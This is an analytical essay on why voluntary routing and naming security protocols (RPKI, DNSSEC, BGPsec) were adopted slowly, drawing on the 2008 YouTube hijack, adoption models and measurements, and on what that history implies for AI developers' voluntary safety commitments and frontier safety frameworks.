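# Why voluntary internet security protocols spread slowly among competitors, and what that implies for AI safety commitments

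## The internet protocols and the AI commitments being compared

The internet's routing and naming systems date from a time when the people who ran them mostly trusted one another, and neither system checks whether the information passing through it is true. Later security protocols add these checks. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) covers routing, which gets traffic to the right network, and the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) cover naming, which turns a domain name into a numerical address. Nobody can order the whole internet to use either one. Tens of thousands of separately owned networks, many of them commercial rivals, each decide whether to adopt them, and after about two decades adoption is still incomplete.

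Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have publicly promised to test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, publish what they find and, in extreme cases, withhold a model. For most of that time no law required any of this, and, as with the protocols, a company that keeps its word takes on burdens that a rival can avoid. The AI promises have only about three years of history, so the protocols' nearly thirty years provide a longer record for judging how such promises may fare.

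### How networks exchange routes

An autonomous system, or simply a network, is an internet provider, large company or university that runs its own part of the internet and exchanges routes with others. Each has a number, and YouTube's was AS36561 in 2008.

Addresses come in blocks. The block 208.65.152.0/22, for instance, contains the 1,024 addresses that share its first 22 binary digits (out of 32). A larger number after the slash means a smaller block, so a /24, which fixes 24 digits, contains only 256 addresses.

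Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find routes to one another. A network that holds a block of addresses announces it to the networks it connects to. Each of them may add its own number to a list and pass the announcement on to its neighbours. Distant networks soon receive a route to the block, which is a list of the networks along the way. A router often has several routes to the same block. It first applies its owner's preferences, such as for a cheaper supplier, and generally breaks ties by choosing the route with the shortest list. But if one route covers a large block and another covers a small block inside it, the router sends traffic for the small block along the more specific route, however long its list.

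BGP does not check whether a network has any right to the addresses it announces. Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, listed this as one of three fundamental vulnerabilities and explained that BGP was designed before the internet became a contentious place. Two neighbouring networks can share a secret key to stop outsiders from inserting messages into their exchange. But the key only proves who sent a message, so a legitimate neighbour can still send wrong information, and Murphy noted that misconfigured and faulty routers had already caused widespread disruption. *Securing BGP*, a survey of the research literature, describes a system of mutual trust with "no explicit presentation of credentials".

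Traffic that follows a false route may be lost, arrive late, or pass through a network whose owner can read or alter it. Engineers use the term "route hijack" for a false announcement that draws traffic to the wrong network, even when nobody meant any harm.

### The YouTube hijack of 2008

The best-known example began in February 2008, when the government of Pakistan ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube, according to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a commentary dated the day of the incident. Pakistan Telecom apparently did so by setting up a route inside its own network that led YouTube's visitors nowhere. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008) pointed out in *YouTube Hijacked* that the block affected only Pakistan at that stage. The trouble started when the route spread beyond the company's network.

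YouTube was announcing the block 208.65.152.0/22. At 18:47 UTC on 24 February, Pakistan Telecom began announcing 208.65.153.0/24, the quarter of that block that held all of YouTube's web servers. Its upstream supplier, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on to the rest of the internet, and within two minutes the false route had spread as far as it ever would. Routers prefer more specific routes, so those around the world sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan. The timing comes from *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East.

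YouTube responded after about 80 minutes, announcing the same /24 itself at 20:07. Routers then had two equally specific routes to choose from, and many chose the one with the shorter path, so some traffic still went to Pakistan Telecom. At 20:18 YouTube announced two /25s, each covering half of the /24. Routers that received these preferred them to the false route, but they reached far fewer networks than the /24 did. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the routes that Pakistan Telecom had originated. RIPE NCC's instruments record route announcements, not traffic, so they cannot show how many people lost access.

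PCCW could have prevented the YouTube hijack. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* attributes the failure to PCCW, which did not validate the route its customer announced, even though BGP relies on "a transitive trust model". RIPE NCC likewise observed that operators could stop such announcements from spreading with filters they were already able to configure. YouTube bore the damage but had no control over PCCW's filters.

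### RPKI: signing and checking routes

RPKI supplies the missing test. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that starts with the regional registries, which allocate addresses. A registry certifies that a cryptographic key belongs to the holder of an address block. In route signing, the holder uses that key to sign a Route Origin Authorization (ROA), a short record of which network may announce the block, and publishes it in an online repository.

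Route checking is called Route Origin Validation (ROV). A network that wants to do it installs a program that downloads the records from all the repositories, verifies the signatures and gives the network's routers a list of address blocks and the networks permitted to announce them. The routers compare incoming announcements with this list.

Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues (2013), in *BGP Prefix Origin Validation*, set out the rules of the comparison, and the YouTube block shows how they work. No such record existed in 2008, but suppose that YouTube had signed one with three entries: the block 208.65.152.0/22, a maximum length of 22 (meaning that nobody may announce smaller pieces of the block), and the network AS36561. A network that checked would then have sorted announcements like this:

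| Announcement | Does a record cover the block? | Does the announcement match it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 from YouTube | Yes | Yes | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from Pakistan Telecom | Yes | No: wrong network, and too small a piece | Invalid |
| 208.65.153.0/24 from YouTube | Yes | No: too small a piece | Invalid |
| A block whose holder has signed nothing | No | Nothing to match | NotFound |

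So the check would have immediately caught Pakistan Telecom's announcement, which carried Pakistan Telecom's own number. It would also have flagged YouTube's emergency announcement of the /24, unless YouTube had first changed its record to permit smaller pieces. Permitting them in advance is risky because the check looks only at the end of the list, where the route supposedly begins, and Mohapatra and colleagues concede that an attacker can defeat it by writing the rightful network's number there. If YouTube's record had allowed pieces as small as a /24, an attacker could have announced the /24 with YouTube's number, received a Valid result, and drawn traffic away from the genuine /22. Mohapatra and colleagues advise readers to think of the system "more as a protection against misconfiguration" than as security in the strong sense.

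Each network decides how to treat an Invalid route, which under the standard is "a purely local policy matter." Router software that follows the standard will not discard an Invalid route unless the operator has configured it to, so a network can check every route and still send traffic down a false one. A network that also rejected NotFound routes would cut itself off from everyone who had not signed.

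### DNSSEC: signing and checking names

A computer needs an address before it can send traffic, but it usually starts with only a name. *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (Sadeghi Jahromi, Abdou and van Oorschot, 2025) divides the address lookup into two stages. In the first, the user's computer queries a resolver, a server typically run by the user's internet provider or by a company such as Google or Cloudflare. In the second, if the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a hierarchy of servers. A root server refers it to the servers for the last part of the name, which refer it to the servers for the domain itself, which hold the address.

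The Domain Name System, designed in the 1980s, had no built-in security. An attacker who gets a resolver to accept a forged reply can send the user to an address of the attacker's choosing. The resolver may also store the forged reply and return it to everyone else who looks up the same name.

DNSSEC lets the resolver detect the forgery. To protect a fictional bank's domain, bank.example, the bank's DNS operator (often a hosting company) creates a pair of keys, signs the domain's records with the private key and publishes the public one. A forger could do the same with another pair of keys, so the registry one level up, which runs .example, publishes a fingerprint of the bank's public key and signs the fingerprint with its own key. The root does the same for .example. A resolver that checks signatures already has the root's public key installed, so it can verify each link from the root down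 to the bank's address. Each fingerprint is stored in a DS record. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) explains that this record links the domain's signing key into the chain of trust.

The check has three main outcomes, much as in RPKI. If every link is valid, the resolver passes the answer on. If the registry's signed records show that the bank has no fingerprint on file, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and passes the answer on, as it would have before DNSSEC. If there is a fingerprint but the signatures do not match it, the resolver returns an error and the bank's site fails to load. Because the resolver cannot distinguish a forgery from a clerical mistake, a wrong DS record takes the bank offline for every user whose resolver checks, while users of other resolvers are unaffected.

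### Two halves, two parties

Each protocol requires one party to sign and another to check the signatures. The holder of an address block signs its routes, and other networks check them. The operator of a domain signs its names, and resolvers run by others check them. A block or domain is protected only if its holder signs and others check. Neither party can do the other's part, and it is disputed whether each gains enough from its own part to justify the effort.

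DNSSEC is the older of the two protocols. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the largely volunteer body that writes internet standards, published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997 and the core of the version now in use in 2005. The root was not signed until July 2010, so the chain of signatures lacked its top link for the first thirteen years. Work on RPKI began at the IETF in 2006, two years before the YouTube hijack, and the registries began issuing certificates in 2011, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). The standard for route checking followed in January 2013.

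The following adoption figures both measure signing. IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, found in September 2026 that 70.3% of the address blocks in global routing had a Valid route. For DNSSEC, APNIC reports that 7% of domains had a secure delegation, a signed link to the level above, in 2025.

### What AI developers have promised

Leading AI developers made their first joint promise in July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (EPIC, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). Eight more joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

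The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, some firmer than others. The companies committed to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means attacking their own products to find faults, with particular attention to weapons, cyberattacks and models that can copy themselves. They promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. They also promised to publish a report with each significant new model, reward outsiders who find flaws, and develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. The remaining commitments are less demanding. The companies agreed to "work toward information sharing", to prioritize research on societal risks, and to build AI that helps with problems such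 as cancer and climate change.

Commitments about particular models cover only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, the red-teaming promise would never apply to a company whose new models always trailed the leaders'. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text sets no deadlines or penalties and appoints nobody to verify compliance. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations.

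The next round of commitments was broader and, as written, much stronger. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

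Unlike the White House text, the Seoul text had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has the full wording. Companies would set thresholds at which a model's risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how they would stay below them. The text also contains the most demanding commitment in either document: "In the extreme, organisations commit not to develop or deploy a model" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

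Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has crossed one. It also promises to tell the public how it has carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justifies.

### Frontier safety frameworks

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a developer's safeguards to what its most capable models can do. A few companies already had one. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates that company's Preparedness Framework to December 2023. Many of the other signatories waited until the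 deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris during the February 2025 summit, lists frameworks just out from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42.

OpenAI's framework shows how the mechanism is supposed to work. OpenAI picks a type of harm to track, such as biological and chemical weapons, and defines two levels of capability in advance. A model reaches "High" if it meaningfully improves novices' ability to create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI tests its models against these definitions and does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI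 plans to release it.

Not every framework goes that far. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, compared the twelve that existed in December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards on deployed models. Nine define thresholds of dangerous capability, nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Ten come from the original Seoul signatories, and the other two come from Nvidia and Magic, a small developer. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had published no framework. IBM had summarized its existing practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

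A developer writes its own framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic (2026) calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", and METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of it, the latest numbered 3.4. But such frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, though it still leaves each developer to describe the thresholds it uses.

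Companies face much the same choice in adopting the protocols as in keeping the AI commitments. A provider that checks routes spends engineers' time and risks cutting off its own customers by mistake, partly for the sake of address holders it has never dealt with. A developer that delays a model while it builds safeguards gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers. In both cases, competitors can decline to do the same. RPKI and DNSSEC have spread slowly and unevenly under those conditions. What that implies for the AI commitments depends on why the protocols spread as they did, which is disputed.

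## The view that free riding and network effects hold adoption back

One explanation for the slow spread is economic. A network that adopts a security protocol pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to others or arrives only after others have adopted too. Two problems can produce this result. With a network effect, a practice becomes more valuable to each adopter as others join, so the earliest adopters lose and later ones gain. With free riding, a network benefits from others' adoption without adopting, so it prefers to leave the work to them however many have joined. The two are easy to confuse because no network wants to go first in either case, but only a network effect stops holding adoption back once enough networks have joined.

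### The tipping point

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, built a simple model of the network effect to work out how DNSSEC might get started. Each internet user decides whether to adopt a security technology at a fixed cost, c. The benefit of adopting depends on x, the share of all users who have already done so:

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

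Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and M is the benefit to each adopter once everyone has adopted. The benefit starts at zero and rises quickly at first, then more slowly, and Q scales the curve so that it ends at M. A user adopts once B(x) exceeds c, so the tipping point is the share x at which B(x) equals c, which is x = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1).

Suppose that M is 3, which makes Q about 19.1. If adopting costs 1, the tipping point is 1.72 / 19.1, or about 9% of users. If it costs 2, the tipping point is 6.39 / 19.1, or about 33%, so doubling the cost nearly quadruples the share needed. At a cost of 2, everyone would gain 1 if everyone adopted. But nobody starts, because the first adopter would pay 2 for no benefit, and even a user who joined after a tenth of the others had adopted would pay 2 for a benefit of about 1.07. Past 33%, each new adopter makes the technology more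 attractive to the rest, and adoption spreads to everyone without help.

A penalty for not adopting lowers the tipping point. If non-adopters must pay 0.5, adopting effectively costs 1.5 instead of 2, and the tipping point falls from 33% to about 18%.

These percentages depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Under Metcalfe's law, an older rule in which the benefit rises linearly with the number of other members, the tipping points for costs of 1 and 2 would be 33% and 67%. Ozment and Schechter drew their curves without estimating M or c for any real protocol, so the model explains how adoption could stall but cannot show that a particular protocol has stalled for this reason.

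The model also assumes that users can see what others have done, adopt instantly, and lose nothing by waiting. In earlier work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, which Ozment and Schechter discuss, firms instead anticipate what the others will do. If the firms are identical and each knows that the others see the same advantage, they all switch to the better standard, however entrenched the old one is. They get stuck only when they are unsure whether the others see that advantage. If that is right, a believable announcement might encourage adoption as much as a subsidy. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that network effects often cause market failure, because those who would gain can bargain with those who would lose. Ozment and Schechter thought such bargains were difficult in practice because the gains are often spread thinly over many users.

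DNSSEC has a network effect between domain holders and users. Signing a domain is worth more when more users have software that checks signatures, and the software is worth more when more domains are signed. Ozment and Schechter compare the two groups to video shops and owners of video recorders. The registries in the middle have a different problem, because they pay for a service that mainly benefits their customers. In 2006, VeriSign, which ran .com, kept records for 40 million names in memory, and signing them all would probably have taken more memory than its servers had.

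### The trouble with unsigned messages

Protocols that prove who sent a message face an additional obstacle. In Ozment and Schechter's example, Bob has adopted a system for signing email and receives an unsigned message that claims to come from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may be genuine if she has never adopted the system. Bob cannot tell which, so he must either accept unsigned mail and lose most of the benefit of checking signatures, or reject it and lose mail from every honest person who does not sign. Rejecting unsigned mail does Bob the most harm when few people sign, which raises the number of adopters needed to reach the tipping point.

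Bob's difficulty disappears if he can securely learn whether Alice signs. SSH, a protocol for controlling remote computers, keeps a record of which servers have proved their identity before and checks that they do so again. In DNSSEC, Bob can learn whether Alice signs from the registry's signed records.

RPKI solves the problem only for signed address blocks. If YouTube had signed its block in 2008, a network that checked origins could have rejected Pakistan Telecom's announcement even if nobody else on the internet had signed anything. APNIC's *Is secured routing a market failure?* (2022), an essay by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, argues that a signing system can mark what is valid but not what is invalid, so a client facing partial adoption is "no better off". That is too strong for origin checking, but it does hold for blocks whose holders have not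 signed. On the mailing list of the North American network operators' group, NANOG (2026), the engineer James Bensley wrote that networks were years away from rejecting unsigned routes, because that would require signed records for more than 95% of address blocks. About 70% of blocks have a Valid route.

### Free riding

In Ozment and Schechter's model a user who stays out gets nothing. Free riding arises when the benefit reaches everyone, adopter or not. Suppose that five networks can each adopt a practice that costs the adopter 3 and gives every one of the five, the adopter included, a benefit of 1. Each network's payoff then depends on how many of the other four adopt:

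| Others who adopt | Payoff from adopting | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Each network ends up with 2 if all five adopt and 0 if none does. Yet in every row of the table, a network is better off by 2 if it stays out, because an adopter spends 3 and gets back only 1. There is therefore no tipping point at which enough others have adopted to make adopting the better choice. A network that drops out when all the others have adopted raises its own payoff from 2 to 4 and cuts everyone else's from 2 to 1.

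*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) draws the same distinction for many kinds of choices. Sometimes a group is stuck with the worse of two stable outcomes, and communication alone may be enough to move it, because the better outcome would sustain itself once people reached it or confidently expected it. In other situations, including the many-person prisoner's dilemma in the table, the better outcome requires coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's.

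The hockey helmets in Schelling's title could be an example of either kind. In 1969 a player told *Newsweek* that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." If the players mainly feared ridicule, requiring helmets for one season might have been enough, since players would no longer stand out for wearing one. If helmets made players perform worse, as many believed, they would have taken them off again when the rule lapsed.

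The same difference applies to internet protocols. When a network effect holds adoption back, one push past the tipping point is enough. The economists Heal and Kunreuther show more generally that where people's choices reinforce one another, a bad stable outcome can tip into a better one. In the model with a cost of 2, a government that got a third of users to adopt could then withdraw. In the five-network game, it would have to threaten each network with a penalty above 2 and keep the threat in place. The difference matters most when the cost recurs, because a network that must keep paying engineers to maintain its checks can stop at any time, while one that has paid a one-time cost has no reason to undo the work.

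A group can gain from cooperating even when others free ride. Schelling asked how large the group must be for its members to gain if all outsiders refuse to join. In the five-network game, three members would only break even, so the group needs at least four. Each of the four would get a payoff of 1, while the network that stayed out would get 4. But any of the four could raise its payoff to 3 by leaving, so even this smaller group needs an agreement that its members can enforce.

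Filtering forged source addresses presents a nearly pure free-rider problem. Every packet of data carries its sender's address, and an attacker can forge that address, for example to make a flood of traffic harder to trace. An internet provider can discard outgoing packets whose addresses do not belong to its customers. Murray points out in *Why Internet Protocols Need Incentives* that this stops the provider's own network from sending forged packets but not from receiving them. Murray cites measurements from 2009 in which 31% of the internet clients tested could send packets with any source address they chose, and repeated measurements had found no improvement. APNIC's *Network protocols and their use* (2019) reports that operators were ignoring the recommendation to filter about as much as they had twenty years earlier, despite massive damage from the attacks that filtering would hinder.

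Murray put RPKI in the same class, with high private costs and little private benefit for early adopters. Murray compared such technologies to catalytic converters, which few drivers would have bought voluntarily because other people breathe most of the cleaner air. The comparison no longer fits route signing well, since most address blocks now have signed records. Unlike filtering, signing protects the signer's own addresses, at least against false announcements that reach networks that check those records.

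### Huston's case for a market failure

In an APNIC essay, Huston argues that routing security suffers from both problems. Operators in a deregulated industry make the changes that raise their returns, so he asks who will repay a network for securing its routes. He considers two candidates and rejects both.

Customers cannot see routing security and do not choose a provider for it. In a 2024 talk, *Is Infrastructure Security an Internet Market Failure?*, Huston concluded that providers are discouraged from checking routes, and hosting companies from signing domain names, because they cannot charge more for doing so.

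The companies behind websites and apps will not pay for routing and naming security either. They cannot count on every network along the way to be secure, so they protect themselves with TLS, which encrypts web traffic and makes a website prove its identity. An attacker who diverts a bank's traffic generally still cannot pose as the bank. In his talk, Huston put the additional value of partly deployed routing and naming security, for an application that already uses TLS, at "Zero!"

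Routing security is partly a public good, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't leave less for others. When a network secures its routes, it improves the routing system that all networks share, so its competitors benefit for free. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the internet's development, suggests that this work may benefit competitors more than the network's own customers.

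Huston describes an extreme network effect. If security depends on protecting the whole path and not just its origin, the individual adopter benefits "when the last operator adopts this technology, not the first". In Ozment and Schechter's terms, the tipping point is close to 100% adoption.

There is a tension in this argument, because a market fails only when people's separate choices leave the group worse off than it could have been. If TLS really left nothing for secure routing to add, networks that declined to pay for it would be making the right choice for the group as well as for themselves. Huston's later slides, *Why is Securing the Internet's Routing System so hard?* (2026), give a better reason to call this a market failure. They describe how an attacker can use a false route to get around TLS. The attacker diverts traffic meant for a domain's name servers, passes the test that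 a certificate authority uses to confirm who controls the domain, and receives a certificate in the victim's name. Browsers will then accept the fake site as real. Secure routing would therefore protect the certificate system that websites rely on, but no single website has much reason to fund it.

The pattern of adoption partly supports Huston. The 2026 slides describe signing as very widespread, while most networks have never taken up checking. *Keep Your Friends Close, but Your Routeservers Closer* (2023) found that just over 27% of networks rejected false routes, and that most of those were providers that did so to avoid losing their customers' traffic. Networks at the edge of the internet, which earn nothing by forwarding traffic, checked less. We would expect this if networks follow their private interests. But it also means that some networks have a private interest in checking, which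 they would not have if checking were a pure public good.

### How little partial path security adds

The best evidence for a late tipping point comes from BGPsec, the protocol meant to protect the whole path. An attacker can evade ordinary route checking by claiming to be directly connected to the rightful network. Under BGPsec, each network signs an announcement before passing it on, but the signatures are useless once the announcement has crossed a network that does not take part.

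Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, asked how much security a partial rollout would add if origin checking were already universal. Using a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks, they simulated attacks in which the attacker falsely claimed a direct link to its victim. Each network followed the usual commercial order, preferring routes through customers that paid it, then through peers that exchanged traffic with it for free, then through providers it had to pay. It broke ties by taking the shorter route. They measured security as the average share of networks that still chose a genuine route to the victim.

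With origin checking alone, that share was at least 60%. Origin checking stops the attacker from posing as the victim, which makes the false path one step longer, and many networks then choose the genuine route simply because it is shorter.

The benefit of BGPsec depends on how strongly its adopters prefer secure routes to cheaper or shorter ones. In a survey of 100 network operators, 10% said they would rank security first, 20% said they would rank it below cost but above path length, and 41% said they would rank it below both. The others did not answer.

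| Where networks rank security | Operators who would do so | Upper limit on networks protected, whoever adopts | Gain for large content companies when about half of networks adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above everything | 10% | About 100% | At least 26 points |
| Below cost | 20% | 89% | At least 9.4 points |
| Below cost and path length | 41% | 75% | At least 4 points |

Under the most popular ranking, BGPsec could add at most 15 percentage points to the 60% that origin checking already protects. With half of networks secured, the average gain across all victims was about 24 points if networks put security first and far smaller otherwise.

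Lychev and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to "downgrade attacks". In one example, a web-hosting company has a fully signed route to its destination through a provider that it pays. An attacker offers a false, unsigned route through a peer that charges nothing. The company ranks cost above security, so it switches to the false route. Such attacks work especially well against the largest networks, which most others must pay to reach. Securing all 13 of these networks and the edge networks that buy service from them covered a fifth of the internet, but it improved the adopters' own protection by less than 0.2 points when security was given either of the two lower rankings.

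The simulations also include a case of free riding, in which a US Department of Defense network avoided an attack without adopting BGPsec itself, because its provider, Cogent, had adopted it. Other networks were harmed, including a Polish provider that switched from a genuine route to a false one after its own supplier moved to a secure but much longer path.

A simulation that uses one ranking for all networks cannot predict exactly what real operators would do, though adding more than 550,000 possible links to the map left the overall trends unchanged. Later events fit the simulation's pessimistic results. *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly*, from the Dutch domain registry SIDN, reports that BGPsec must wait for the next generation of routing equipment. Huston's 2026 slides conclude that because networks are unlikely to deploy BGPsec everywhere, there is "little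 value in deploying it anywhere". APNIC's *Beyond origin validation* (2026) argues that as origin checking spreads, simple hijacks become less rewarding for attackers and attacks that nobody checks for become more rewarding.

Yet how late the tipping point comes depends partly on the protocol's design. *ROV++* simulated hijacks like YouTube's, in which the attacker announces a smaller piece of the victim's address block. With 5% of edge networks participating, ordinary route checking prevented fewer than 5% of these hijacks, while a modified form prevented more than 90%. *BGP-iSec* proposes a version of path security that gives early adopters significant protection. If engineers can redesign a protocol to benefit its first users, part of the apparently economic obstacle to adoption is technical.

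### Remedies

Ozment and Schechter use their model to compare ways to get past the tipping point. The table below applies their main remedies to the network effect with a cost of 2 and a maximum benefit of 3, and then to the five-network game.

| Remedy | Against the network effect | Against free riding |
|---|---|---|
| Full mandate: everyone must adopt or pay a penalty | A penalty above 2 moves even the first adopter, and can end after a third have adopted | A penalty above 2 works for as long as it lasts |
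| Partial mandate: only some must adopt | Binding a third of users brings in the rest | The others stay out |
| Bundling: adopters also get something else they want | An extra worth 0.5 lowers the tipping point from 33% to 18% | The extra must be worth more than 2 to each adopter |
| Coordination: a group adopts together | A group of just over a third gains immediately | A group of four gains, but each member does better by leaving |
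| Subsidy: someone else pays part of the cost | A payment of 1 lowers the tipping point from 33% to 9% | Each adopter needs more than 2 |

Sometimes a single organization is large enough to get nearly the full benefit of a technology as soon as it switches, whether or not anyone else does. Companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, and SSH spread easily because people mostly used it to reach their own employer's computers.

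For DNSSEC, Ozment and Schechter ruled out a full mandate because no government could impose one on the whole internet. They expected that bundling, subsidized software and a partial mandate for US government agencies would together be enough for widespread adoption "by those who would benefit from it". Twenty years later, only about 7% of domains have a complete chain of signatures. The forecast could still be right if few domain holders would benefit from DNSSEC, but then the network effect is not what has kept the others from adopting it.

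Huston agrees that the market has failed but has doubts about mandates. The APNIC essay acknowledges that a rule binding every network would prevent free riding. But it describes the technology as immature, and notes that a national rule would burden one country's networks while false routes kept arriving from others. By 2024 Huston was calling such rules regressive, arguing that value had moved from the shared network to the applications that run over it.

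### What this view implies for AI safety commitments

On this view, AI developers mostly face a free-riding problem, because when one developer holds back a dangerous model, the risk falls even for those that hold nothing back. One company's restraint does not generally make restraint more valuable to the next. If a rival has already agreed to delay a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the public is safer, but a second company that does the same still gives up revenue. If the second company also loses customers to a rival that carries on, its temptation to drop out is stronger than any in the five-network game.

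Some of the promises of July 2023 do have network effects. Sharing information about threats is more useful when more companies take part. Marking AI-generated images has the same difficulty as Bob's unsigned email, because nobody can conclude that an unmarked image is genuine while some generators leave no mark. A joint launch might be enough for these promises, but it would not be enough for the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks remain too high. A summit can get sixteen companies to sign on the same day, but each company faces the choice again with every new model, and on this view each then has the same reason to leave the sacrifice to the others.

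This diagnosis assumes that adopters get back less than they spend. In the five-network game, each adopter spends 3 and gets back 1. If it got back 4, because a hijack or an AI accident would mainly hurt whoever had failed to prevent it, every player would adopt regardless of what the others did. The cost of adopting can also fall, and a cost below 1 would have the same effect.

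## The view that voluntary adoption works once costs fall and norms form

Signed records covered 12% of the IPv4 address blocks in global routing in January 2019 and 52% by August 2024 (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption*). IPv4 is the older and more widely used kind of internet address. Few of the networks involved had any legal duty to sign. People who trust voluntary adoption think useful technologies normally spread this way, slowly while the tools are poor and few engineers understand them, then faster once the work gets easier and colleagues elsewhere have done it safely.

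*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) measures the adoption of route signing against Everett Rogers's scheme, which groups the adopters of an innovation by when they join: the first 2.5% are innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority and the last 16% laggards. In early 2025, 49.3% of the organizations that held addresses directly from a registry had signed for at least one block, which puts route signing at the end of the early majority.

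The scheme cannot be used to predict that the other half will follow, because it assumes that everyone eventually adopts. It would place DNSSEC, with 7% of domains signed, in the early-adopter stage, where it has been for years. The case for voluntary adoption therefore depends on what is stopping the remaining networks from signing.

### What keeps networks from signing

Testart and colleagues compared public routing data with the signed records from January 2019 to August 2024 to calculate the share of each network's announced addresses that the records covered. Most networks had signed records for nearly all of their addresses or almost none. Coverage varied with a network's region, size and line of business, and with how many other organizations used its addresses.

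Records covered 73% of IPv4 address space in the European and Middle Eastern registry's region, but only 32% in North America and 28% in Africa. Small networks, defined as those that announce a single block, generally trailed large ones by one to two years. In the Asia-Pacific region, however, small networks had kept pace from the start, and more than half of their address space was signed, compared with 22% for small networks in North America. Testart and colleagues credit the Asia-Pacific registry's training and outreach, which is plausible, but they did not measure how much training any network had received.

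The study did not measure awareness either, although Wolff (2024), in *Why is Routing Security Adoption Moving So Slowly?*, a summary for the Internet Society, writes that government and educational networks have "even less awareness of RPKI and fewer incentives to adopt it". The data show only that these networks sign less. In the study's main table, coverage was about 22–24% for academic networks and 16–20% for government networks, but the study's text gives a figure below 5% for one group of government networks. The study's own explanation is partly economic, since a university's users are unlikely to switch to a competitor with safer routing.

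The clearest practical obstacle is that many address blocks have several users. *Removing Barriers to RPKI Adoption* (Testart, 2026) gives the example of 208.186.48.0/20, a block held by the telecoms company Allstream and announced by AS21541. Two other networks announce smaller blocks inside it. If Allstream signed a record for AS21541 alone, both smaller routes would become Invalid, and networks that check routes against these records would drop them. Allstream has to find out who uses each piece and arrange three records instead of one, and a second example requires seven.

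This helps explain why some of the largest networks have signed so little of their address space. In 2024 the records covered 0.1% of the address space announced by Lumen and 0.55% of Cogent's. PCCW, which relayed the YouTube hijack in 2008, had reached 97%. Testart and colleagues found that the slower networks tended to have more complicated arrangements with customers. Comcast, by contrast, went from about 10% to 98% within months in 2021.

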